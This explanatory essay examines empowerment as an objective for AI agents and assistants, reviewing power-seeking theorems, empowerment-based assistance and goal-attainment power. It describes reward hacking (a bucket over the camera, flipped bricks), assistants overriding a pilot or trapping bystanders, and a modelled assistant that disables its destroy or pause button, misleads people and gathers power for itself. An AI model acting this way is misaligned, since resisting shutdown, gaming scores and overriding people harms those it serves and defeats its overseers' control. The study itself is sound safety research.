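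Another objection supposes that the designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a set of many harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can never leave. In a small version with three dream states and two lamp states, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in three-fifths of the possible arrangements, so by the same counting argument most agents would enter Dreamland. If we reply that a sensible agent would treat all the dream states as much the same, then the number of states is no longer strong evidence about shutdown either.

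Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. In his example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two outcomes would describe someone who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person. Whether an AI system could easily have ended up with different values depends on how it learns, which the theorems do not model.

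Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to make one choice than another if the first offers the whole range that the second does, and more. If the extra range extends in every direction, the agent is almost certain to make the first choice. Survival and free information usually increase power in this sense, so the result supports part of the older argument.

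But Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of choices by power can predict what such agents will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any one outcome, after which the other three are equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

| What the agent values | Rule one out | Raise one |
|---|---|---|
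| Any outcome except one bad one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one good outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The numbers are the agent's chances of getting an outcome it likes. An agent that is easy to please prefers the first choice, and one that is hard to please prefers the second. Without knowing which kind of agent we have, we cannot say which choice gives more useful power.

Tarsney thinks the argument becomes more predictive if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would appeal to agents with nearly any goal, unless they already expected to do very well or pursuing it had serious downsides. He thinks the argument may predict little in a world with many powerful parties. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If a group of friends would all go along with anyone's suggestion for a pizza,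 each friend has complete power over the toppings.

### When power is the reward

These objections are about whether power-seeking follows from other goals, so they are much weaker if power itself is the reward. Thorstad has other values that outweigh the money he could get by robbing banks, but an agent whose only goal is empowerment has no other values. We also don't have to ask what it would do under rearranged rewards, because we know what its reward is.

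Tarsney's result about incomplete rankings is also no longer an obstacle. Once someone has fixed the sensor, the horizon and the rest of the calculation, every state has an empowerment score. The agent prefers states with higher scores, even though the score may be a bad measure of power in general.

Some doubts remain because power measured in bits is not the same as power over people, as the keypad with the unread logbook showed. An empowerment-maximising agent might also prefer a harmless Dreamland. The robot on the open grid has 3.70 bits over two steps, so a choice among 16 distinguishable dream states, which gives 4 bits, would be a reason to go there. The robot would then be safe but useless, and it would have this reason to go only if Dreamland offered more empowerment than it could get outside.

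Thorstad cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans could remove some of an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. An empowerment-maximising agent could therefore have a reason to keep people around, though it wouldn't necessarily leave them free to do as they like.

An agent also may not acquire the goal its designers reward. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In places with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests, pursuing the means instead of the end. Thorstad thinks such mistakes become less likely as systems grow more capable and train on more varied experience. But an empowerment reward would deliberately make the means the goal, so even an agent that learned it correctly would pursue the means.

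### Raising the score without gaining useful control

Agents sometimes earn rewards in ways their designers did not intend. In one case Thorstad cites, researchers rewarded an agent for having few unwatered tomatoes in view. It put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any dry tomatoes, and stopped watering. In another, researchers wanted a system to put a red brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for how high the top of the red brick was when the system let go. The system stood the red brick on end and let it fall.

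Neither agent was maximising empowerment. The bucket trick would not work for an agent that was, because the bucket would make it see the same thing whatever it did. The corresponding trick for such an agent is to make its sensor show more differences. A robot could, for example, write down each move where its camera can see the writing, with the same effect as the bystander's notebook. It could also make its camera more sensitive, so that scuffs on the floor counted as separate outcomes.

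These are predictions about what an agent might do if it could change its own sensor or create a record. The evidence from empowerment research is less direct. Song and colleagues found that invalid commands raised the empowerment scores of customer-service agents, but they were only measuring the agents, not training them to raise the score. Methods that learn skills can likewise reward trivial differences, and an agent could also exploit errors in a learned estimate of empowerment.

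Designers can reduce the problem by choosing which differences count. Salge and colleagues counted only the agent's location, so the agent gained nothing by arranging blocks in patterns that didn't help it move. They expected a sensor for nearby blocks could lead the agent to build a variety of other structures. Restricting the sensor prevents some tricks, but the designer then decides which kinds of control are worth having, which a universal objective was meant to avoid.

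### A help with exploration

Empowerment looks more useful when an agent has a task but rarely receives a reward. Suppose a robot earns a point only when it puts a block in a box. If it moves at random, it may never earn one and so have nothing to learn from. A bonus for being able to affect things gives it a reason to approach the block, where it has a chance of earning the point. Seitzer and colleagues found that rewarding robot arms for influence over objects reduced the experience they needed, which supports this use.

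Catenacci Volpi and Polani describe a related 2019 study by Leibfried and colleagues, in which agents learned to control complex simulated robots, including a humanoid, by maximising a mixture of task reward and empowerment. The mixture improved performance early in learning. This is evidence that empowerment can help an agent learn a task, but not that it can replace the task.

People seem to explore in a similar way. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed the choices of 29,493 people who played Little Alchemy 2, in which players start with four elements and combine them to create up to 720 objects. It found that players tried both to find combinations that worked and to make objects that would help them create still more objects.

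This preference disappeared in a version of the game without recognisable meanings, which suggests that players used what they knew about the world to guess which objects would be useful. The study is good evidence that empowerment helps explain human exploration. But the aim of the game is to create more objects, so the study doesn't show that people would pursue options for their own sake when doing so conflicts with their goals.

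The task reward and the empowerment bonus conflict for the robot with the match. Suppose lighting the candle earns 3 points, and each step with 1 bit of empowerment earns a bonus of 0.5 points. If each later step counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, keeping the match forever is worth 5 points, so the robot never lights the candle. If the bonus instead falls to zero once the robot has learned how the match works, waiting then earns nothing, so the robot lights the candle.

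A temporary bonus therefore avoids the permanent conflict that comes from making empowerment all or much of the objective. But the agent could still learn to gather means of control and keep doing so after the bonus ends, much as the agent with the keys did after training on a different reward. This is a reason to test the agent without the bonus, in situations where more control would not help with its task.

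### Whether ideal agents maximise empowerment anyway

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. A variant called Self-AIXI also learns to predict its own actions. They argue that one term in Self-AIXI's mathematics amounts to variational empowerment, the kind of estimate that uses a learned guesser. On this view, such an agent seeks power directly as well as for the sake of future reward, which could weaken the distinction between a reward for empowerment and a reward for a task.

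If they are right, leaving empowerment out of the reward would not be enough to remove the drive for it. But interpreting a term as empowerment doesn't make empowerment the agent's only objective. Hayashi and Takahashi also prove that, under suitable conditions, Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, so in the long run it cannot keep giving up substantial reward to preserve its options, as the robot does when it refuses to light the candle. AIXI is also impossible to compute, so it is a separate question whether systems people can build would have the same drive.

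## Why maximising a human's empowerment can fail the human

An AI system could also try to raise a person's empowerment instead of its own. A robot that clears a box from a doorway doesn't have to know whether the person in the room wants a book from next door, some fresh air or a clear way out, because an open doorway helps her with all three.

Most methods of assistance try to find out what the person wants. In an *assistance game*, for example, the human and the machine share a reward that only the human knows, and the machine must infer it from the human's actions. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) lists several drawbacks of learning from people's preferences: a reward function may not capture people's values, those values may change, and a system that optimises a learned version of those values may turn to manipulation or power-seeking. An assistant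 that maximises a person's empowerment can avoid having to infer what the person wants.

### From robot laws to coding assistants

In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that robots must not harm people, must obey them and must protect themselves. A robot can follow such rules only if it understands words like "harm". Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the replacement as needing no language and combining three heuristics based on empowerment, one of which keeps the human's empowerment high.

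In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues turned the idea into a training method by adding a bonus for the human's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary task reward. They estimated the bonus by simulating random actions and measuring how varied the final states were. This measure is easier to compute than channel capacity, but random events can make the final states vary even if the human controls none of them.

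One test used Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a pilot steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The assistant was a copilot that could override the pilot's controls. With a moderate bonus, it steadied the craft and helped the pilot land. With a large bonus, it tended to override the pilot and keep the craft hovering, because a craft in the air can still go in many directions, unlike one on the ground.

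In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues replaced the random simulations with a learned estimate of effective empowerment, the influence a person exercises under her own policy. Like Du's group, they mostly used gridworlds and simple games. Ellis and colleagues then applied the idea to language models that help people write programs. These models often suggest a long block of code that starts well and then goes wrong, leaving the programmer to find and fix the mistake.

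The researchers reasoned that a programmer has little influence while typing predictable code, since anyone could have guessed what came next. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where a real decision begins. The training method works as follows:

1. Take a program that a person wrote, and cut it at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how probable the person's actual continuation is, one piece of text at a time.
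3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest exactly that text.

For example, the threshold might be 0.5, and the next four words of the program might have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Multiplying them one by one gives 0.90, 0.81, 0.65 and 0.19. Only the last product is below the threshold, so the assistant learns to suggest the first three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

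In one test, a language model simulating a programmer tried to solve difficult coding problems with an assistant's help. The new method raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over ordinary fine-tuning. In a study with 18 people, 14 (78%) preferred the new assistant to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% less of the code they had accepted, and the assistant made 38% fewer suggestions.

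This is good evidence that a coding assistant should stop when it is unsure what the programmer wants, but much weaker evidence about maximising empowerment in general. The assistant learned to imitate human-written text, so people's goals were already in the training data, and the threshold only set how much it imitated. The assistant could also only suggest code, which the programmer was free to reject.

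### Cannell's argument that empowerment is almost enough

Jacob Cannell has argued on an AI safety forum that maximising human empowerment is almost all that is needed to align a powerful AI system with human values. Like Turner's theorems, his main argument starts from the idea that power is useful for many different goals. One person may want to found a hospital in thirty years and another to sail around the world in old age, but both would benefit from money, health and knowledge today. According to Cannell, the more weight people give to the distant future, the more closely the best plan for their values matches the best plan for their empowerment. An AI system could then use empowerment in place of values that nobody knows how to write down.

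Cannell also points out that values change. Errors in a model of someone's values grow as it predicts further ahead, so a long-range forecast should allow that she could come to want many different things. Keeping her options open serves all of them. He expects that a system with this objective would aim to hand over power to people, and might eventually give them all its computing resources.

Cannell says "almost" because of short-term choices. An AI system that maximised only empowerment would always have someone save money instead of spending it on a good meal. For such choices, Cannell would use a learned model of human values, which he thinks is much easier to build than a model of what people will value in the distant future.

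Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves. Evolution may have given us curiosity and a sense of fun because they tend to make us more capable, but that doesn't mean we value them only for that reason. Children play long before they could know that playing will be useful. An AI system that valued fun only for the power it brings would therefore pursue goals for us that differ from our own. Byrnes added that the values least like empowerment are the ones that determine whether the distant future is worth having.

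He also asked how the objective would distinguish between two ways of making someone more powerful. An AI system could spend Monday gathering resources and give them to her on Tuesday, or it could spend Monday brainwashing her to be hungrier for power, so that she gathers more for herself from Tuesday. Cannell replied that a system more capable than humans would do better to create the wealth itself. Brainwashing would then be inefficient, but nothing in the objective penalises it.

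Cannell agreed that evolution built in fun as an approximation of empowerment, and that pleasure and long-term power can conflict. He thought learned values could handle the conflict for now, and that it would matter less in a future where people could have any pleasure at any time for free.

Zhao, who decided against a research project on human empowerment partly because of this problem, argued that people sometimes want to commit to a decision and accept its consequences. Tourists on a deep-sea submarine trip and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree give up options on purpose. Zhao took the hovering spacecraft as experimental evidence of the problem, because the pilot wanted to land and the copilot prevented it.

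Cannell answered that most such choices convert one kind of power into another. The tourists exchange money for knowledge and a story to tell their friends. He blamed the hovering on a badly chosen setting and a game that was too short. If the craft had limited fuel and the crew could live on the surface for years, landing safely would give them more options than staying in the air until they crashed. Zhao replied that choosing the right period is difficult. If it is too short, the system holds people back from useful commitments, and if it is too long, it has them hoard money forever.

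The sharpest disagreement was about a person who decides, after centuries of good life, that she wants to die. Cannell accepted that a system maximising her empowerment would oppose this, but he counted this in the objective's favour because he thinks a fully aligned system would also prevent suicide, by relieving the suffering behind it. Critics replied that the system would also resist smaller sacrifices of power, and that if people have to overrule it to get what they want, it isn't aligned with them.

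Cannell's argument about the long term is more convincing for a single day than for a lifetime. As he says, someone who wants to travel in ten years has good reason to save today. In the tenth year she should spend the money, but an assistant that still maximises her long-term empowerment will have her keep saving. If the assistant never changes this advice, she will never travel. It could use learned values to decide when she should stop saving, but the scheme's success would then depend on having learned those values correctly.

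### When helping one person disempowers another

Most work on assistance considers one assistant and one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander. Their simulated world is a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal cell, earn a point for reaching it and then get a new goal. The assistant receives a reward for the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps, but not for the bystander's.

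After training, the researchers calculated how much influence the bystander had lost:

D = J(random assistant) − J(trained assistant)

J is the bystander's empowerment added up over a run, with later steps counting for less. If D is positive, the bystander has less influence with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random. A bystander who moves to one of four cells with equal probability has 2 bits of effective empowerment. If the assistant blocks a doorway so that the bystander can reach only two of those cells, the bystander has 1 bit.

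The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. They also trained assistants with a different objective, to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table shows how often the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
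| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some of the harm came from obstruction. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and waited inside it. In other cases the assistant failed to help. A bystander who started in a corner behind a box stayed there, because moving the box did not help the user.

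The goal-inferring assistants did at least as much harm, so the problem doesn't come from empowerment alone. The two objectives gave similar results for the weaker assistants, but clearly different results for the two assistants that could move any box. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander to stop it from getting in the user's way. The empowerment-maximising assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander would move at random, so it may already have allowed for the interference. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

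The percentages measure how often the bystander lost influence, but not how much. The choice of a random assistant as the baseline also matters, because its moves sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, and a robot standing still would never do that.

As a remedy, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 110 layouts, in 106 of which the original objective had disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the reward users earned. Using it requires someone to decide how much each person should count, and the assistant has to know what every bystander can do, which may be unrealistic in a crowded place.

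### From reaching goals to revealing them

With only one person to help, the assistant can still give her the wrong kind of influence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues examine this by relating empowerment to two other quantities. One is how likely she would be to reach each of N possible goals if she pursued it. The other is *goal revelation*, the number of bits that an observer would learn about her goal, on average, by watching what happens. They prove that the quantities form a chain:

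B(s) ≤ I(G; ξ | s) ≤ I(A → ξ | s) ≤ E(s)

G is her goal, and the observer initially considers each of the N possible goals equally likely. ξ is the path of states that follows from s, and I(G; ξ | s) is goal revelation. The next term is the directed information from her actions to the path, and E(s) is her closed-loop empowerment over the whole path. Goal revelation cannot exceed the terms to its right because her goal affects the world only through her actions.

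B(s) is a minimum that follows from her chances of success. It assumes that no path satisfies two goals at once, and the proof goes as follows:

1. The observer guesses that her goal was the one she reached.
2. If she reaches her goal with an average probability of c, this guess is right at least that often.
3. *Fano's inequality*, a standard theorem, limits how much uncertainty can remain after a guess that is wrong with probability 1 − c. The limit is H(1 − c) + (1 − c) log₂(N − 1).
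4. Subtracting this from the initial uncertainty, log₂ N, gives the least that the observer must have learned.

In its simplest form, the result is:

B = log₂ N − H(1 − c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1)

With four goals and certain success, B is 2 bits, so her path reveals her goal completely. If she succeeds nine times in ten, B is 1.37 bits, and if she succeeds half the time, it is 0.21 bits. If she succeeds one time in four, which is no better than chance, B is 0, and it remains 0 for lower values of c.

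An assistant that makes a person better at reaching her goals therefore guarantees some goal revelation and some empowerment. But goal revelation and empowerment don't guarantee that she gets better at reaching her goals, and the researchers construct an example for each way this can fail.

### Seven switches and four locked rooms

In the first example, a person stands in a hall that opens onto four rooms. She has four possible goals, each of which is to be in a different room. The hall also has a board of seven switches that do nothing except change position. At each of three steps she can try to enter a room, flip one switch or wait. The robot either makes the doors work and freezes the switches, or makes the switches work and locks the doors.

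If the switches work, she has eight distinguishable choices at each step, since trying a locked door has the same result as waiting. Over three steps, that makes 8³ = 512 paths, or 9 bits. If the doors work, she can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps and then stay there, or she can remain in the hall. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 paths, or 3.70 bits.

| | Switches work | Doors work |
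|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Goals she can reach | None | All four |

A robot that maximises the human's empowerment will lock the doors. Adding more switches or steps increases the difference in empowerment without limit, while goal revelation cannot exceed 2 bits because there are only four goals to tell apart.

Counting whole paths makes the difference larger but doesn't cause it. Under the 2005 definition, which counts only the final state, she can leave the board in any of 64 patterns (6 bits) or end in one of five places (2.32 bits), so the robot would still lock the doors.

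Few real assistants have to choose between switches and doors, but the structure of the example is common. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare it to caring whether a room is clean but not where each particle of dust lies. A rich environment has far more details that a person could control than goals that a person holds, so an assistant can often add more bits of empowerment through the details than through the goals.

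### A drinks machine with swapped buttons

Goal revelation ignores useless switches, but the second example shows why it isn't a better objective than empowerment. Suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee, and a person is equally likely to want either. The machine produces the drink on the label nine times in ten and otherwise produces nothing. An observer learns what the person wanted if a drink appears and learns nothing otherwise, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

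Now suppose someone swaps the wiring and she keeps pressing the button for the drink she wants, so she never gets it. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out what she wanted, because getting tea now means she wanted coffee. Goal revelation is therefore still 0.9 bits, although her chance of success has dropped from 90% to 0. The minimum goal revelation implied by her success rate drops from 0.53 bits to 0.

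The same thing happens with any measure that ignores which goal belongs to which outcome. Another participant in the debate with Cannell imagined an extreme case in which an encryption device scrambles a person's actions and the result decides the fate of the universe. She would have enormous influence but could not use it to get anything she wanted.

A person who discovered that the buttons were swapped could press the other one. The example assumes that she doesn't adapt, which is more realistic if the interface is complicated or keeps changing. Siddharth Reddy and colleagues had noticed the problem in 2022 while training interfaces to maximise the mutual information between a user's commands and the results. They assumed that people give more erratic commands when an interface is confusing, so the system could treat steady commands as a sign of a good interface. Measuring success directly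 doesn't require this assumption, but it requires a list of goals.

### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra's group also ran simulations to see how far the measures agree in worlds not designed to make them disagree. They generated 1,000 random worlds with 50 states each. In every state, a person chose one of eight actions, each of which led to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. Any outcome could be the person's goal, and she always took the action most likely to achieve it.

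On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment and 0.497 bits of goal revelation. The person's chances of success guaranteed 0.274 bits of that goal revelation. The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8% of the worlds, and the state with the most goal revelation also had the best chances of success in 41.8% of them.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the agreement to a coin flip, but choosing among 50 states at random would give only 2% agreement. When the measures disagreed, the choice was usually still good. On average, the state with the most goal revelation had more empowerment than about 98% of the others. So in these worlds, an assistant that maximised empowerment would often do reasonably well by the other measures too.

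However, the worlds contained no swapped buttons and no useless switches, since every outcome was a possible goal. The researchers acknowledge that adding either could reduce the agreement between empowerment and goal revelation to zero. Their rank correlation also fell as the worlds grew, from 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes.

They propose using a related formula to monitor systems after release. Let p be the share of sessions in which users achieve what they were trying to do, and let q be the share of all the possible goals that an average session happens to satisfy. Goal revelation is then at least:

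p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

If users succeed 80% of the time and an average session satisfies a quarter of the possible goals, the result is 0.96 bits. If they succeed only 25% of the time, the result is 0, because they do no better than chance. A decline over several months could be an early sign that people are losing control. But if nobody ever succeeds, the formula gives 0.42 bits, so whoever monitors the system has to check that the success rate (p) is higher than the chance rate (q). The researchers advise against training a system on this number, since that would give it an incentive to corrupt the measurement.

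### Goal-attainment power

The main alternative to empowerment starts from success. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power by how many goals she could reach and how reliably. A goal g is a set of states she might want the world to be in. Her capability C(s, g) is 1 if the world is already in such a state. Otherwise, unless the process has ended, it is:

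C(s, g) = γ × E[C(s′, g)]

Here s′ is the next state if she pursues g, and γ is slightly less than 1, so reaching the goal sooner counts for more. C is therefore a discounted probability of success. Her power combines all her possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ determines how much reliability matters, and the researchers suggest a value of 2. With that value, someone who can reach either of two goals with certainty has log₂ 2, or 1 bit, of power. Someone who can reach any of four goals, but each only half the time, has log₂(4 × 0.5²), or 0 bits. With an exponent of 1, both would have 1 bit.

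Average-goal power also covers many possible goals, but it assumes that the agent acts optimally for each. Heitzig and Potham instead use a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. The assistant needs to know what a person would do under each possible goal, but not which goal she has.

### Sharing power among people

An assistant that affects many people has to combine their power into one number. Heitzig and Potham use:

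P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I(s))

The sum includes everyone, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. The table shows the result for two people who have 4 bits in total, with ξ set to 1.

| First person | Second person | Combined power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| 3 bits | 1 bit | 0.68 bits |
| 4 bits | 0 bits | −0.09 bits |

Yang and colleagues' joint objective adds up empowerment, so it would treat these three cases alike. Under Heitzig and Potham's objective, the equal split is best. If one person has 0 bits, no amount of power for the other can raise the total above 0. More generally, Heitzig and Potham prove that giving any amount of power to 2^ξ − 1 people who had 1 bit each (three people when ξ is 2) cannot make up for taking away another person's last bit.

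This would give an assistant a reason not to trap a bystander in a corner, provided its model includes the bystander. The full objective also includes people's future power at a discount, gives extra weight to times when they have little power, and penalises uncertainty. The assistant chooses higher-scoring actions more often, but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham prefer this because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and maximising it could damage those aspects.

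### What such an assistant would do

In one simple model, an assistant decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. The model assumes she is about 7.4 times as likely to choose the option she wants as any particular other option. With more options, she can reach more goals, but she also makes more mistakes.

| Options on the menu | Chance of choosing correctly | Power |
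|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits |

The assistant would offer about six options. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would offer as many as it could, because channel capacity does not depend on her mistakes.

An assistant guided by goal-attainment power would also sometimes ask people to confirm an order. If they give the wrong order one time in ten and delay does little harm, it would ask for one confirmation before obeying. It would make binding promises when it could, because people can plan better if they know what it will do. Heitzig and Potham also hypothesise, without a formal analysis, that it would follow social norms and divide resources fairly.

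The predictions about switching the assistant off are more worrying. In a model with a pause button and a destroy button, the assistant disables the destroy button for most settings, because destroying the assistant would permanently remove the power it gives people. It usually leaves the pause button working, but not if it expects people to use the buttons too often or if they would lose too much power without its help. So the more useful the assistant is, the more reason it has to prevent people from pausing it. Heitzig and Potham also accept that the assistant might mislead people about each other's intentions if that helped them to cooperate, and that it might gain more power for itself than it gives to anyone else.

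### Choosing the goals and the model of the person

Goal-attainment power avoids the mistake with the seven switches only if someone chooses the right goals. Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one possible goal. Suppose there are five goals, one for being in the hall and one for being in each of the four rooms, however the switches are set. Ignoring the small discount for delay, the person then has log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of power if the doors work and 0 bits if only the switches work, so the assistant opens the doors.

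But the requirement also allows a separate goal for every pattern of switches. She can then reach 64 goals with the switches and only five with the doors, so the assistant locks the doors to give her 6 bits instead of 2.32. The original problem returns if the list of goals is detailed enough to include everything. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a system could influence the choice of goals to raise its score.

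The results depend just as much on the model of human behaviour. If the assistant with the menu thought the person was about 20 times as likely to choose correctly, it would offer 19 options instead of six, and her real power would fall from 1.09 bits to 0.69. An assistant that helps build its own model of people might also settle on one that makes its actions look more empowering than they are. Heitzig and Potham call this "wishful thinking" and want independent researchers to look for such failures. They have not yet tested the objective in experiments, and computing it exactly is impractical in a large world.

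They also suggest a compromise in which the assistant learns which goals a person is likely to have and gives those more weight. The switches would then count for little if nobody cared about them. But the assistant would again have to infer what people want, and it might get this wrong.
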